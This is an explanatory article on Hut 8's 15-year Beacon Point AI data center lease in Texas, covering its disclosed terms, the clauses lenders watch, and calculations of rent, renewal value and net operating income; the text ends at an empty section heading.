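# Hut 8's Beacon Point AI data center lease: terms, value and financing

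## Hut 8, the Beacon Point site and how a data center lease works

Beacon Point is a data center campus under construction in Nueces County, on the Texas coast near Corpus Christi. Hut 8, a Miami company that began as a bitcoin miner, owns it. On 6 May 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced that an unnamed company with a high credit rating had leased the first building for 15 years and would fill it with computers for training and running AI models. Hut 8 values the lease at $9.8 billion over those 15 years, or about $25.1 billion in total if the tenant stays for another 15. Quartz (2026) reported that the same tenant leased a second block of the same size in July, which filled the campus.

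### From mining bitcoin to leasing buildings

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to add entries to bitcoin's ledger, and the winners earn new coins. Electricity is a large part of the cost, so miners looked for cheap power, often in places that few other large users wanted. AI developers now need power on the same scale, and a site with a working grid connection can be worth more to them than to a miner.

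The current Hut 8 was formed in November 2023, when Hut 8 Mining, a Canadian firm, merged with US Bitcoin Corp. It is named after the hut at Bletchley Park where Alan Turing worked during the Second World War (Hut 8, 2025). Asher Genoot became chief executive in February 2024 and moved the company away from mining in stages. In 2025 Hut 8 and Eric Trump launched American Bitcoin, which took over most of the mining. American Bitcoin is now listed separately on the stock market, but Hut 8 still owns a majority of it. In early 2026 Hut 8 sold four gas-fired power plants in Ontario.

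Hut 8 calls its remaining business "power-first", meaning that it secures land and a grid connection before deciding what to plug in. Mining can be a quick first use for a site. Hut 8's annual report for 2025 gives the example of Vega, a site in the Texas Panhandle whose contract required it to start drawing power by the second quarter of 2025. That was too soon for an AI data center, so Hut 8 built a mining facility there in under a year, for about $455,000 per megawatt. For Beacon Point, Genoot gave a cost range of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt on Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A company can build a mining facility on a guess about demand, but it wants a signed tenant before spending more than ten times as much per megawatt on an AI data center.

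The first such tenant came in December 2025, at the River Bend campus in Louisiana, and Beacon Point followed five months later. The newest lease runs for 18 years and uses about 200 megawatts that are already connected and live, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (1 December 2026).

Hut 8 has signed large data center leases but so far earns little from them. In the first quarter of 2026, Hut 8 (2026) reported revenue of $71.0 million, of which $66.0 million came from the computing segment, mainly bitcoin mining, and $1.3 million from the segment that will collect the data center rent. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* therefore overstated the role of AI rent when it described it as "becoming the dominant line" in Hut 8's results. Whether the company makes a profit still depends on the price of bitcoin. Losses on digital assets, mostly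 on paper, came to $295.7 million that quarter and produced a net loss of $253.1 million. Analysts' forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) put the data center segment's revenue at $5 million in 2026, $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028, when it would make up more than 80% of the total. Those forecasts cover all of Hut 8's campuses and depend on buildings that are not yet finished.

### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant pays

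In this kind of lease, the landlord provides the land, building, power connection and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) described the agreement as one "to provide computing power", which is slightly inaccurate because Hut 8 will not own or run the computers.

The tenant's half probably costs more. On its *Data Centers* page, written largely for local residents, Hut 8 estimates that the first phase will require an investment of about $8.5 billion, covering both the data center and the computing equipment. At $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, the building would cost $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion, and the rest is presumably the tenant's hardware. This explains why a large data center customer told Genoot, as he relayed to analysts, that the building's price matters less than its on-time delivery, since a delay leaves very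 expensive chips idle.

The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) because power limits how many computers a building can run. Almost everything written about Beacon Point uses two megawatt figures. *IT capacity* is the power available to the tenant's computers, which is 352 MW in the first building. *Utility capacity* is the power the grid company agrees to supply, which must also run the cooling, cover electrical losses and leave a reserve. The first building has about 500 MW of utility capacity, or roughly 1.4 MW for every megawatt of IT capacity. The Next Web reported that about 650 MW of the campus was still unleased in May, apparently by subtracting 352 MW of IT capacity from 1,000 MW of utility capacity. The correct remainder was about 500 MW of utility capacity, enough for one more building like the first.

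The lease is *triple-net*, meaning that the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Suppose a landlord charges $100 a year in rent and pays $30 for these costs itself. It keeps $70, or $60 if the costs rise to $40. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays $70 in rent and covers the costs directly, so the landlord keeps $70 in both cases. Genoot told analysts that the landlord's only remaining costs at Beacon Point are the building's structural frame and the landscaping. He added that Hut 8 is not exposed to changes in electricity prices.

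The lease is also *take-or-pay*, which means the tenant owes rent on the capacity it has contracted for, whether or not it uses it. A tenant that installed only 200 MW of computers would still pay for 352 MW. This protects Hut 8 if demand for AI is weaker than the tenant hoped, but not if Hut 8 finishes construction late. In its annual report, Hut 8 lists penalties payable to customers and a delayed start to the lease among the risks of building data centers.

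The tenant has committed to the first 15 years, called the *base term*. It then has three *renewal options* of five years each, which bind only the landlord. If the renewal rent is set in advance, a tenant will tend to stay when rents elsewhere have risen and leave, or bargain for a lower rent, when they have fallen. Rent from the option years is therefore much less certain than rent from the base term, even though the $25.1 billion figure includes both.

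Rent at Beacon Point rises by 3% a year under a clause called an *escalator*. A rent of $100 in the first year becomes $103 in the second and about $151 in the fifteenth. The 15 payments add up to roughly $1,860, an average of $124 a year. The $9.8 billion *base-term contract value* in Hut 8's headline is the same kind of sum, with no discount for payments due later.

*Net operating income*, or NOI, is the rent less any property costs that the landlord cannot pass on to the tenant. Hut 8 expects NOI of $9.8 billion over the base term, the same rounded figure as the contract value. On the call, Chris Brendler of Rosenblatt Securities asked whether that meant a margin of 100%, and Genoot answered that it was above 99.9%. That is plausible for a triple-net lease, but profit will be much lower than NOI. Hut 8 defines NOI before deducting head-office costs and depreciation, and it must also pay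 interest on several billion dollars of construction debt.

The value of a 15-year lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay the rent. Credit rating agencies grade that ability with letters. S&P and Fitch use AAA for the highest rating, followed by AA, A and BBB, with pluses and minuses for the steps between. Ratings of BBB− or higher (Baa3 or higher on Moody's scale) are called *investment grade*, and many insurers and pension funds buy little debt rated below that. Hut 8 calls its tenant "high investment grade", which Genoot defined as AA− or better, the top four of the ten investment-grade steps.

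A Hut 8 subsidiary called Beacon Point DC LLC, the *project company*, owns this project and borrows against it alone. In June 2026, Hut 8 closed $4.25 billion of notes to pay for construction (Hut 8, 2026). Genoot's finance chief, Sean Glennan, had promised a month earlier that any such debt would be *non-recourse*. If the project failed, lenders could take the building and the lease, but they would have no claim on Hut 8's bitcoin or its Louisiana campus. Hut 8 would lose whatever money it had put in.

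### A mining site that found a better tenant

Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for American Bitcoin, a mining company, so it had a customer it could count on before any AI tenant had agreed to use the site. Genoot told analysts that having that customer let Hut 8 develop the site without taking "speculative risk". According to him, many people believed that nobody could build a large data center in the area.

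That is too strong. American Bitcoin is a majority-owned subsidiary of Hut 8, and its income rises and falls with the price of bitcoin. Its leases with Hut 8 run for five years. On the same call, Genoot said it was not looking to grow very aggressively, and Hut 8 already managed more than 700 MW for it. It could well have taken part of the campus, but it seems unlikely to have taken a full gigawatt. The fallback still made the early spending less risky, which had some value for a site that had yet to attract an AI customer.

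Hut 8 changed its plan for the site late. Its annual report lists a 1,000 MW "Site 02" in Texas whose use was still "TBD" at the end of 2025. This is almost certainly Beacon Point, since no other project on the list matches it in size. Over the next three months, Hut 8 contracted for power with the local utility, paid its contribution to the grid works and began building a substation. The lease followed in early May. Hut 8 now states on its page for residents that the 525-acre site is not a bitcoin mine.

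### From 224 to 352 megawatts

Hut 8 originally designed the first AI building for 224 MW of IT capacity, which suited the chips on the market at the time. It later reworked the plans with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, raising the capacity by 57% to 352 MW.

The extra capacity comes from denser racks. A rack is a cabinet that holds a stack of servers, and each generation of AI hardware draws more power per rack. According to Hut 8's annual report, Nvidia's Blackwell chips require 120 kilowatts per rack. As an illustration, 224 MW would supply about 1,870 racks at that level. If each rack drew around 190 kilowatts, the same number of racks on the same floor would draw 352 MW. Denser racks need heavier electrical equipment, and they also need stronger cooling because nearly all of the power turns into heat. At Beacon Point the cooling water circulates in sealed pipes. Hut 8 expects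 one filling to last four to seven years and plans to bring the water in from outside the county.

Hut 8 described the redesign as fitting "within the same land and utility footprint". This is true of the land, but it is true of the power only for the campus as a whole, whose agreement with the utility stayed at 1,000 MW. The building now needs 500 MW of utility capacity, while Genoot put the first design at around 300 MW at one point in Hut 8's call and 330 MW at another. Grid power per building therefore rose about as fast as computing capacity, so the redesign added little or no computing capacity per megawatt.

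A rough count for the whole campus leads to the same conclusion. A gigawatt would have supplied three buildings of the first design, with 672 MW of IT capacity in total, and now supplies two buildings with 704 MW. Hut 8 gained mostly speed and concentration. It could lease half the campus at once, build two buildings instead of three, and keep the spare land.

Genoot said the redesign raised the base-term value of the lease from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion. That is just under $28 million per megawatt of IT capacity both before and after, so the tenant is paying the same rate for more capacity.

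### The utility and the contractors

AEP Texas, a subsidiary of the utility group American Electric Power, connects the campus to the grid. Its agreement with Hut 8 covers the full 1,000 MW, with the first power due in early 2027. Hut 8 says it has paid in advance for all the grid equipment its load requires, so that households bear none of the cost.

Jacobs, an engineering firm, leads engineering, purchasing and construction management. King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that acted for Hut 8, described the contract with Jacobs as a "multi-billion dollar construction agreement". On many such projects, the manager buys and supervises on the owner's behalf, and the owner bears most of any cost overrun. On others, the contractor guarantees a price. Jacobs's stated role and the law firm's description don't show which arrangement applies at Beacon Point.

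Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, supports those systems at Beacon Point, as it does at River Bend. The building's design follows Nvidia's DSX reference architecture, a standard plan for very large AI data centers. Genoot called Nvidia a "technology partner" when an analyst asked how its role related to the tenant's.

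## What the company has disclosed about the lease terms

Hut 8 has disclosed terms of the Beacon Point lease in several places. The outline is in its announcement of 6 May. Other terms appear in the quarterly results it published the same day, in Genoot's remarks to analysts that morning, and in a report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) four weeks later.

### Where each term comes from

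The lease announcement describes a triple-net lease for a building with 352 MW of IT capacity. The lease has a 15-year base term, a 3% escalator and three five-year renewal options. Hut 8 also said in the announcement that it expects to deliver the first data hall, one of the large rooms that hold the racks, in the third quarter of 2027.

In its announcement, Hut 8 did not state who decides whether to renew the lease. Bloomberg reported that the tenant does, which is the usual arrangement and almost certainly right. The company also did not give the rent for the renewal years, but the lease probably fixes it in advance, since the $25.1 billion total fits a rent that keeps rising by 3% a year until year 30. The announcement also omits how early the tenant must give notice and whether the tenant could renew for only part of the building.

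In its first-quarter results, Hut 8 described the lease as "triple-net, take-or-pay" and said that the terms matched those at River Bend. The lease announcement does not use the phrase "take-or-pay", but Genoot repeated it on the call, and Hut 8 (2026) applied it to the second Beacon Point lease in August. The phrase comes from energy contracts and probably adds less than it seems to, because an ordinary lease already requires tenants to pay for space they don't use. For a data center, it mainly rules out rent that varies with how much power the tenant uses.

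Press summaries of the deal also mention "no termination for convenience", meaning that the tenant cannot leave merely because it no longer wants the building. The phrase comes from Hut 8's earnings call, where Genoot, the chief executive, used it to describe the Beacon Point and River Bend leases together, without quoting a clause. It appears in neither the lease announcement nor the first-quarter results. It is probably accurate, because a chief executive who misstated so basic a term to investors would risk a lawsuit. But it does not cover termination for cause, so the tenant may still have the right to leave if, for example, the landlord is a year late or the power keeps failing.

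When KBW analyst Steve Glagola asked why the tenant had not taken the whole campus, Genoot said that the tenant had a right of first offer on the remaining capacity, with a short period of exclusivity in which to decide. Hut 8 therefore had to offer the second building to this tenant before leasing it to anyone else. The tenant took that building in July, which left no capacity for the right to cover. Hut 8 (2026) said that the second lease was on "substantially the same terms" and gave it the same $9.8 billion value, with the first hall due in the second quarter of 2028. The two leases may still differ in ways the company did not list.

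Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), dated 4 June, gives the most exact description of the building. US-listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between quarterly reports, and Hut 8 used this one to announce its plan to sell notes to pay for construction. It describes a "turnkey" facility, which the landlord hands over ready for the tenant's computers, with the 352 MW spread over six data halls. The report also refers to the "Data Center Lease Agreement (as amended, the 'Lease')", which suggests that the parties had already changed the contract.

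Hut 8 did not attach the lease to that report, whose only exhibits are illustrative financial figures and a data file for the cover page. A redacted version may still be public, because US companies can instead attach an important contract to a quarterly or annual report and black out sensitive passages. The announcements describe the lease in the landlord's own words without quoting any clauses, and the landlord has good reason to emphasize the terms that favor it because it has bonds to sell.

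### An idle half, a tax rise and a late hall

The lease is take-or-pay, so Hut 8 collects the full rent, which it expects to average $655 million a year, even if the tenant leaves capacity idle. If the tenant used only half of the building, leaving 176 MW idle, a lease that charged by use would bring Hut 8 about $327 million a year less.

If half the data center is idle because the cooling has failed and Hut 8 is at fault, the tenant may be entitled to a cut in rent. The size of the cut depends on lease wording that the announcements leave out.

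The announcements don't say whether the tenant could sublet a hall it didn't need or hand it back to Hut 8. Subletting would do Hut 8 little harm, since the original tenant normally stays liable for the rent. A right to hand halls back would undo much of the take-or-pay promise, but it seems unlikely, because Genoot's remark about termination would be badly misleading if the tenant could give up the building one hall at a time.

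If the annual property tax bill rises by $10 million, the tenant pays the increase and Hut 8's NOI still averages $655 million. If Hut 8 had to pay it, average NOI would fall about 1.5% to $645 million, and the increase would cost the company $150 million over 15 years. The disclosed terms cover nearly all of this case. The main gap is the period before handover, when no tenant is paying yet and the tax presumably counts as a construction cost.

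Hut 8 remains responsible for the structural frame and the landscaping. Genoot's margin of more than 99.9% implies that these cost less than about $655,000 in an average year. That seems plausible for routine upkeep, but it would cover little of the repairs after a serious storm, and Nueces County is on the Gulf coast. The tenant pays the insurance premiums. Whether it would also keep paying rent while a damaged building was out of use usually depends on a lease's clause on damage and rebuilding. Hut 8 warned in the lease announcement that it may face unknown costs that it cannot pass on.

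The disclosed terms are least helpful if Hut 8 delivers a hall late. If the six halls are equal in size, each has about 59 MW and brings in roughly $88 million in its first year. A delay of six months therefore puts about $44 million of rent at stake. What happens to that money depends on when rent starts and when the lease ends:

- If rent starts when Hut 8 delivers the hall, and each hall then has its own 15-year term, the $44 million arrives later but Hut 8 still collects it.
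- If rent starts on delivery but the whole lease ends on a fixed date, Hut 8 loses the $44 million.
- If rent starts on a fixed date whether or not the hall is ready, the tenant pays it anyway.

Some data center leases start rent on a fixed date even if the hall is unfinished. KBRA, a credit rating agency, reported "date certain rent commencement" in the leases behind $14 billion of notes for a Michigan project. This seems less likely at Beacon Point. Genoot told analysts that "the delayed damages are not the issue" and that the real harm from lateness would be to Hut 8's credibility. He appears to have meant compensation that Hut 8 would owe its tenants, and a tenant would not normally pay rent on an unfinished hall while collecting damages for the delay. The announcements do not include the amount of those damages, any cap or grace period, or the length of delay, if any, that would allow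 the tenant to cancel.

Hut 8 could try to recover its losses from its contractors. Genoot said that partners such as Jacobs have delivery obligations that meet Hut 8's commitments to its customers. But the construction contract on which King & Spalding advised is separate from the lease, so the landlord would owe the tenant first and then have to claim from Jacobs. If the contract with Jacobs has a lower cap on damages, or excuses more kinds of delay, the landlord would bear the difference.

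Jacobs's title did not specify who pays if construction runs over budget. According to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on how leases affect bond ratings, the project has a guaranteed maximum price. Under such a contract, the builder usually pays any costs above an agreed ceiling, unless the owner has changed the design. This protects Hut 8 from high steel or labor costs, but does not by itself compensate it for rent lost if a hall opens late.

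### The clauses that matter to lenders

Clifford Chance wrote its briefing for developers who want to borrow against a lease. Lenders rely on the rent for repayment, so any clause that lets the rent shrink or stop is a risk to them. The firm advises on these financings and describes the lease it would like to see. Its list is useful for deciding what to ask about the Beacon Point lease, but it is not evidence of what that lease contains.

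| Clause | What lenders want | What Hut 8 has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Committed term | Long enough to repay the debt, or most of it | 15 years |
| Rent increases | A fixed percentage | 3% a year |
| Property costs | The tenant pays tax, insurance and maintenance | The tenant pays all but the structural frame and landscaping |
| Early termination | Only for serious landlord default or a prolonged outside event, with a fee sized to the debt | No termination for convenience; nothing on other grounds |
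| Service credits | Monthly and overall caps, or a separate operating agreement | Nothing |
| Power curtailment | A capped rent cut in proportion to the lost power, with no right to terminate | Nothing |
| Assignment | Landlord's consent, tied to a test of the new tenant's credit | Nothing |
| Guarantee | From an investment-grade parent, at signing | The tenant itself has the high rating; nothing on a guarantee |

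The terms Hut 8 has announced for Beacon Point are favorable. Clifford Chance calls a 15-year term with tenant extension options a common structure, and notes that rating agencies give little or no value to renewals the tenant can decline. That is a reason to give the $9.8 billion figure more weight than any total that includes renewals.

The missing detail on early termination could matter a great deal. Clifford Chance would let a tenant cancel only the affected phase of a project, if it can cancel at all. A lease could be accurately described as having "no termination for convenience" whether a very late hall let the tenant cancel only that hall or all six. The right to cancel all six would be far riskier for Hut 8 and its lenders.

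Service credits are reductions in rent that a tenant receives when the landlord misses an agreed standard, such as a maximum temperature in the data halls. Average rent at Beacon Point is about $55 million a month, so a 5% credit would cost Hut 8 about $2.7 million. Credits for different failures in the same month can add up, which is why lenders want caps. How much credits matter at Beacon Point depends on who runs the cooling and electrical equipment. Genoot's account of Hut 8's costs shows that the tenant pays for nearly all of the upkeep, but Hut 8 or a contractor could still carry it out. If the tenant runs the equipment, it has little reason to demand credits from Hut 8.

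Power curtailment is a cut in electricity that the grid operator orders, for instance when demand in Texas threatens to exceed supply. Genoot's assurance that Hut 8 has no exposure to electricity prices does not cover such cuts. If the operator cut a quarter of the building's supply for ten days and the lease reduced rent in proportion, Hut 8 would lose about $4.5 million. That loss would be tolerable, but a right to terminate the lease after repeated cuts would be much more serious.

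Clifford Chance also warns about utilities that take back capacity a customer has reserved but not used. If the building were half empty, the tenant could keep paying full rent while its idle halls put the site's power reservation at risk. Hut 8 has announced the size of its agreement with AEP Texas, but not whether the utility can take back unused capacity.

The assignment clause, which governs whether the tenant can transfer the lease to another company, may be the most valuable of the missing clauses. Much of the lease's appeal comes from the tenant's credit rating, and that appeal would be lost if the tenant transferred the lease to a weaker company. Clifford Chance recommends that the landlord's consent depend on the new tenant's rating or net worth, and that the original guarantor stay liable unless the new tenant passes that test. KBRA reported that the tenant in the Michigan leases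 may assign them without the landlord's consent under certain conditions. Hut 8's June report to the SEC gave the tenant's rating only "as of the date hereof", which is ordinary legal caution but means the report contains no promise that the rating will last.

A parent company's guarantee is probably less important at Beacon Point than at River Bend. According to Clifford Chance, a large technology company guarantees an unrated tenant at River Bend. At Beacon Point, an investment-grade company leases the space directly, which fits Hut 8's wording in the June report. A guarantee would matter mainly if the lease let the tenant move its obligations into a subsidiary.

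The credit rating on the Beacon Point notes offers some indirect evidence about the missing clauses. Moody's rated the notes Baa2, one step above the lowest investment-grade rating, and a rating agency would normally review the lease before rating debt that depends on it. Moody's would be unlikely to give an investment-grade rating to a project whose tenant could easily leave or stop paying. The rating therefore makes the worst versions of these clauses unlikely, but it does not show where the caps are or how long a delay the tenant must tolerate.

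### Signs that the lease has changed

The words "as amended" in the June report have two plausible explanations. One is the redesign of the building. On the May call, Hut 8's host described the Beacon Point lease as "signed and upsized", and Genoot put a base-term value of $6.2 billion on the original 224 MW design. A company is unlikely to give such an exact value before it has at least negotiated a price, so the tenant may well have signed for the smaller building and later amended the lease to cover the larger one. In the lease announcement, Hut 8 wrote only that it had "scoped" the first hall at 224 MW, which neither confirms this nor rules it out.

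The other explanation is the bond financing. A developer that signs a lease before arranging its debt may have to ask the tenant for changes that lenders want, such as an acknowledgment that the lenders can take over the lease if the landlord defaults. Hut 8 announced the notes only 29 days after the lease, which is a short but possible time to negotiate such changes. The first explanation is better supported, but both could be true.

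A later change in the total is harder to trace. In July and August, Hut 8 put the combined base-term value of its three AI leases at $26.6 billion. On 1 December it announced a fourth, the 18-year lease, worth $7.2 billion, which should have brought the total to $33.8 billion. But Hut 8 reported $35.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. Without the new lease, that leaves $28.2 billion, or $1.6 billion more than in August. A copying error seems unlikely, because the summary also gives the increase as 26%, which matches adding $7.2 billion to $28.2 billion. Adding $7.2 billion to $26.6 billion would be a 27% increase, and going from $26.6 billion to $35.4 billion would be 33%.

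The total for the three older leases, including every renewal option, hardly changed between July and December. In July, the two Beacon Point leases came to $50.2 billion. River Bend would add about $18 billion if its options work the same way, for a total of about $68 billion. In December, the total for all four leases was $89.1 billion, or $67.8 billion without the new lease's $21.3 billion.

If the base-term total rose while the total with options stayed flat, about $1.6 billion of rent has probably moved from the option years to the committed term. One more committed year on each Beacon Point lease would account for it, since the 3% escalator brings rent in year 16 to about $820 million per lease, or $1.64 billion for both. Two more years on only one of the leases would add nearly the same amount. Converting a whole five-year option would add about $4.4 billion, far too much. River Bend's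 rent is lower, so an extension there would have to last between two and three years, an odd length for a lease. In each case the extra time would have to come out of the option years, because the total with options would also have risen if the options had simply started later.

Higher rent fits the figures less well. Spread over 15 years, $1.6 billion would add about $107 million a year to NOI. With the $400 million from the new lease, that would have raised Hut 8's average annual NOI to nearly $2.3 billion, but the figure in the December summary is about $2.2 billion.

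Extensions at this stage are not unusual. Cipher Digital, another company that grew out of bitcoin mining, lengthened its Barber Lake lease around the time it began booking revenue from AI tenants, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). This makes an extension at Beacon Point plausible but is not evidence that one took place.

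Hut 8's August results include no amendment, so any change probably came between then and 1 December. The secwatch.observer summary does not show which lease accounts for the increase, and a change in how Hut 8 counts the base term could produce the same figures. An extension at Beacon Point is the best explanation, but it is unconfirmed. If it added one year to each lease, the tenant is now committed for 16 years, and each lease has a base-term value of about $10.6 billion, up from $9.8 billion.

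## How the $9.8 billion and $25.1 billion figures are calculated

In its lease announcement, Hut 8 gave the total rent, the yearly average and the yearly increase, but not the rent for any single year. The schedule below is calculated from those terms and is not Hut 8's own projection. For simplicity, it assumes that rent starts on the same day for all six data halls.

### Fifteen years of rent

Call the first year's rent R. With a 3% escalator, the second year's rent is R × 1.03, the third year's is R × 1.03², and the fifteenth year's is R × 1.03¹⁴. The base-term contract value is the sum of all 15:

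Total = R × (1 + 1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03¹⁴)

There is a shortcut for adding up such a series. Multiplying the whole sum by 1.03 moves every term up by one year. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves 0.03 × Total = R × (1.03¹⁵ − 1). Therefore:

Total = R × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) / 0.03 = R × 18.6

Dividing $9.8 billion by 18.6 gives a first-year rent of about $527 million. By the fifteenth year it has grown to about $797 million.

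| Lease year | Rent for the year | Rent per kilowatt per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $527 million | $125 |
| 5 | $593 million | $140 |
| 8 | $648 million | $153 |
| 9 | $667 million | $158 |
| 15 | $797 million | $189 |
| 16 (first option) | $821 million | $194 |
| 21 (second option) | $952 million | $225 |
| 26 (third option) | $1,103 million | $261 |
| 30 | $1,242 million | $294 |

Rounding in the headline figure has little effect on the estimate of first-year rent. A total reported as $9.8 billion could be anywhere from $9.75 billion to $9.85 billion, which would put first-year rent between $524 million and $530 million. The annual average of $655 million is more precise, and implies a total of about $9.82 billion and first-year rent of about $528 million.

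On the schedule above, rent doesn't pass the $655 million average until the ninth year, and the first full year brings in about $128 million less. Hut 8 wrote that it expects $655 million a year "upon stabilization", a property term for when a building is finished and fully let, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a full building brings in that much from the start.

Hut 8's accounts may not show this difference. Under US accounting rules, a landlord normally spreads fixed rent evenly over the committed term, so Hut 8 would report about $655 million of rental revenue each year. The cash rent available to pay its bills would rise from $527 million in the first year to $797 million in the last.

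The escalator accounts for about $1.9 billion of the $9.8 billion. Without it, 15 years at $527 million would come to $7.9 billion.

The River Bend lease offers a rough check on the method. Hut 8 described that lease in the same way, as $7.0 billion over 15 years including a 3% escalator. The formula gives $376 million in the first year and about $553 million in the fourteenth. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026) reports that the illustrative figures Hut 8 gave River Bend's bond investors show revenue of about $547 million in 2041, which would be roughly the fourteenth year. The formula's result is about 1% higher.

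The early years fit much less well. The Energy Mag gives revenue of about $171 million for River Bend's "first full year of operations". But $171 million growing at 3% a year would reach only about $259 million by 2041, so the building can't be full in that first year. The figure probably covers 2027, when Genoot expects River Bend's halls to open in stages between the second quarter and the end of the year. Beacon Point's halls will presumably open in stages too, which would put its first calendar year of rent well below $527 million.

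### What the tenant pays per kilowatt

Data center landlords usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt of IT capacity per month, which allows comparison between buildings of different sizes. Beacon Point's first building has 352 MW, or 352,000 kilowatts. Dividing the first year's $527 million by 352,000 kilowatts and 12 months gives about $125 per kilowatt per month. The average over the base term is about $155, and the figure for the fifteenth year is $189.

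The first-year and average figures differ by almost a quarter solely because of the escalator. A comparison between Beacon Point and another lease therefore has to use first-year figures for both or averages for both. A lease with a lower escalator will look cheaper relative to Beacon Point on averages than on first-year figures.

An extra $10 per kilowatt per month at Beacon Point would bring in $42 million in the first year and, if it rose by 3% a year like the rest of the rent, about $790 million over the base term. On Hut 8's May earnings call, an analyst said the company's rents looked attractive next to those of some listed competitors. Genoot replied that on some deals Hut 8 could probably have pushed for another $5 or $10 per kilowatt per month, but preferred terms that everyone felt good about. He was speaking generally and had an interest in making Hut 8 look like a reasonable partner,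 so his remark is weak evidence that the Beacon Point tenant would have paid more.

### The three renewal options

The same formula works for 30 years. The factor (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 is about 47.6, and multiplying it by $527 million gives $25.07 billion. Hut 8's figure is "approximately $25.1 billion". Each option covers five years at higher rents than the one before:

| Period | Total rent | Status |
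|---|---|---|
| Years 1–15 | $9.80 billion | Committed |
| Years 16–20 | $4.36 billion | First option |
| Years 21–25 | $5.05 billion | Second option |
| Years 26–30 | $5.86 billion | Third option |
| All 30 years | $25.07 billion | |

The match is close enough to show how Hut 8 reached its $25.1 billion figure, which requires rent to rise by very close to 3% a year during the renewals. If rent stayed at its year-15 level, the total would be $21.8 billion. Annual increases from year 16 would bring the total to $23.9 billion at 2% and $26.4 billion at 4%.

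The investor presentation that Hut 8 released with the lease supports the same conclusion. Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Corporate presentation summary* (2026), a machine-written digest, gives average NOI of $837 million a year if the tenant takes every option, which also comes to $25.1 billion over 30 years. Quartr's digest of the July presentation, *Hut 8 (HUT) Transaction presentation summary* (2026), gives a 30-year average of $1.67 billion a year for the two Beacon Point leases together. This is about twice as much, so Hut 8 seems to have used the same schedule for the second building.

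The Next Web reported that the renewals are "at pre-agreed terms", with pricing already locked in. That is probably right, but the arithmetic can't prove it. Some leases reset the rent to the market rate at each renewal, and a landlord with such a lease might still assume 3% growth when calculating a potential total.

Only the tenant can choose whether to renew, although The Next Web also treated the locked-in renewal rents as good news for Hut 8. If the tenant renews, it would pay about $194 per kilowatt per month in year 16. Hut 8 would miss out on the difference if similar space then costs $250, but if it costs $150, the tenant could leave or negotiate a lower rent, unless moving its computers would cost more than it saved.

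About $15.3 billion, or 61% of the $25.1 billion, depends on these choices, the first of which takes effect in about 2042. Thirty years at the first-year rent would total $15.8 billion, and the compounding rent escalator adds the other $9.3 billion.

Bloomberg reported that the lease was worth "at least $9.8 billion". That is fair if only renewals are considered, since a tenant that declines all of them still owes rent for the base term. But the amount isn't guaranteed, because the tenant could fail to pay, and a hall that opens late could reduce the rent or give the tenant grounds to cancel.

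If the tenant has since committed to a sixteenth year, part of the first option is now in the base term. Quartr's *Hut 8 Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) still gives a base-term value of about $26.6 billion for Hut 8's three AI leases, so any such amendment probably came after the third-quarter results.

### Why expected NOI equals the contract value

Hut 8 expects NOI to match the rent, at $9.8 billion, because the tenant pays nearly all of the property costs.

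The matching figures are weaker evidence of this than they look. Both are rounded to the nearest $100 million, so they could still match if Hut 8 bore tens of millions of dollars of costs over 15 years. Genoot's margin of more than 99.9% is more informative.

NOI is useful for comparing properties because it measures what a building earns regardless of who owns it and how they financed it. But it doesn't subtract interest, income tax, head-office costs or *depreciation*, the accounting charge that spreads a building's cost over its useful life.

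If the building costs $3.5 billion, near the middle of the range implied by Genoot's estimate per megawatt, and Hut 8 depreciates it evenly over 20 years, the annual charge would be $175 million. Subtracting that from $655 million of NOI would leave $480 million. A full year's interest on the construction notes, before any repayment, would subtract roughly another $260 million, leaving about $220 million before tax and head-office costs. The 20-year life is only an illustration, since electrical and cooling equipment usually wears out sooner than the building's structure.

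Head-office costs are harder to assign to a single lease. Hut 8's *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed with the SEC, shows general and administrative expenses of $76.1 million for the second quarter and $157.8 million for the first half of the year. They rose to $99.6 million in the third quarter, according to Quartr, although $64.7 million of that was stock-based pay, including one-time awards. The totals also cover American Bitcoin and the search for new sites. Genoot told analysts that Hut 8 would need far fewer people if it only managed its first two AI leases, which is plausible for a landlord whose tenants pay for the upkeep. A fair estimate would charge only part of these expenses to Beacon Point.

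The other costs in the second-quarter accounts are a poor guide to future costs. Depreciation was $39.7 million, but depreciation on Beacon Point can't begin until the building is in use. Interest expense was $51.2 million, even though the Beacon Point notes had been outstanding for less than a month of the quarter. Hut 8 earned $27.1 million in interest on cash it hadn't yet spent, which offset part of that expense.

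US rules generally require a company that publishes a non-standard measure like NOI to show how it connects to the nearest standard one, in this case operating income. The rules exempt forecasts where this would take unreasonable effort, and Hut 8 relied on that exemption. It said it couldn't quantify some of the amounts, and that trying to would suggest a precision that could mislead investors. This wording is common, and the explanation is partly reasonable because the final construction cost is still unknown. But Hut 8 had a cost range when it signed the lease, so it could have given a rough range for depreciation.

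Quartr's summary of the May presentation wrongly gives the average yearly NOI of $655 million as the total construction cost. That cost would mean that the building pays for itself in a year. Dividing $655 million by 352 MW gives the summary's figure of $1.86 million per megawatt, which Quartr's July summary repeats. Genoot's estimate of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt is five to six times as high.

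### What the rent is worth at the start of the lease

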